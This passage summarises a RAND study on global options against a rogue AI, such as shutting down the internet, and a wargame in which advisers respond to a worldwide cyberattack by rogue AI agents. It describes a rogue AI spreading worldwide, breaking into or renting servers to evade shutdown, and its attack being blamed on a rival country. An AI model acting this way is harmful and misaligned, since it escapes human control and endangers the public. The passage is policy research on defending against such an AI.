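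*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, by the RAND researcher Vermeer (2025), covers measures the United States could take alone, quickly and worldwide against an AI that threatened human survival or the American government. Vermeer left out physical strikes on computing or power infrastructure because a first look suggested they would be difficult to carry out on a global scale. He examined three other options, including shutting down the internet, and found that none was likely to be reliable or effective and that all could cause serious harm. He concluded that governments should plan together before a crisis and, above all, prevent one.

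Vermeer's study concerns an extreme case, an AI that can survive without human help and is already spreading around the world. An AI at an earlier stage would need someone to keep paying for its servers, or would have to break into them. Cloud companies could look for suspicious accounts and close them, and a government could cut the power to a particular data center. Vermeer deliberately left out such local measures, so his pessimism doesn't apply to them.

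Identifying the culprit could also take time. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, describes four runs of an exercise in which players acting as the president's top security advisers responded to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who or what was behind the attack, because the international response depended on it. A government that mistook a rogue AI's attack for a rival country's might bomb that country's data centers while the AI kept running on rented servers in the government's own country.
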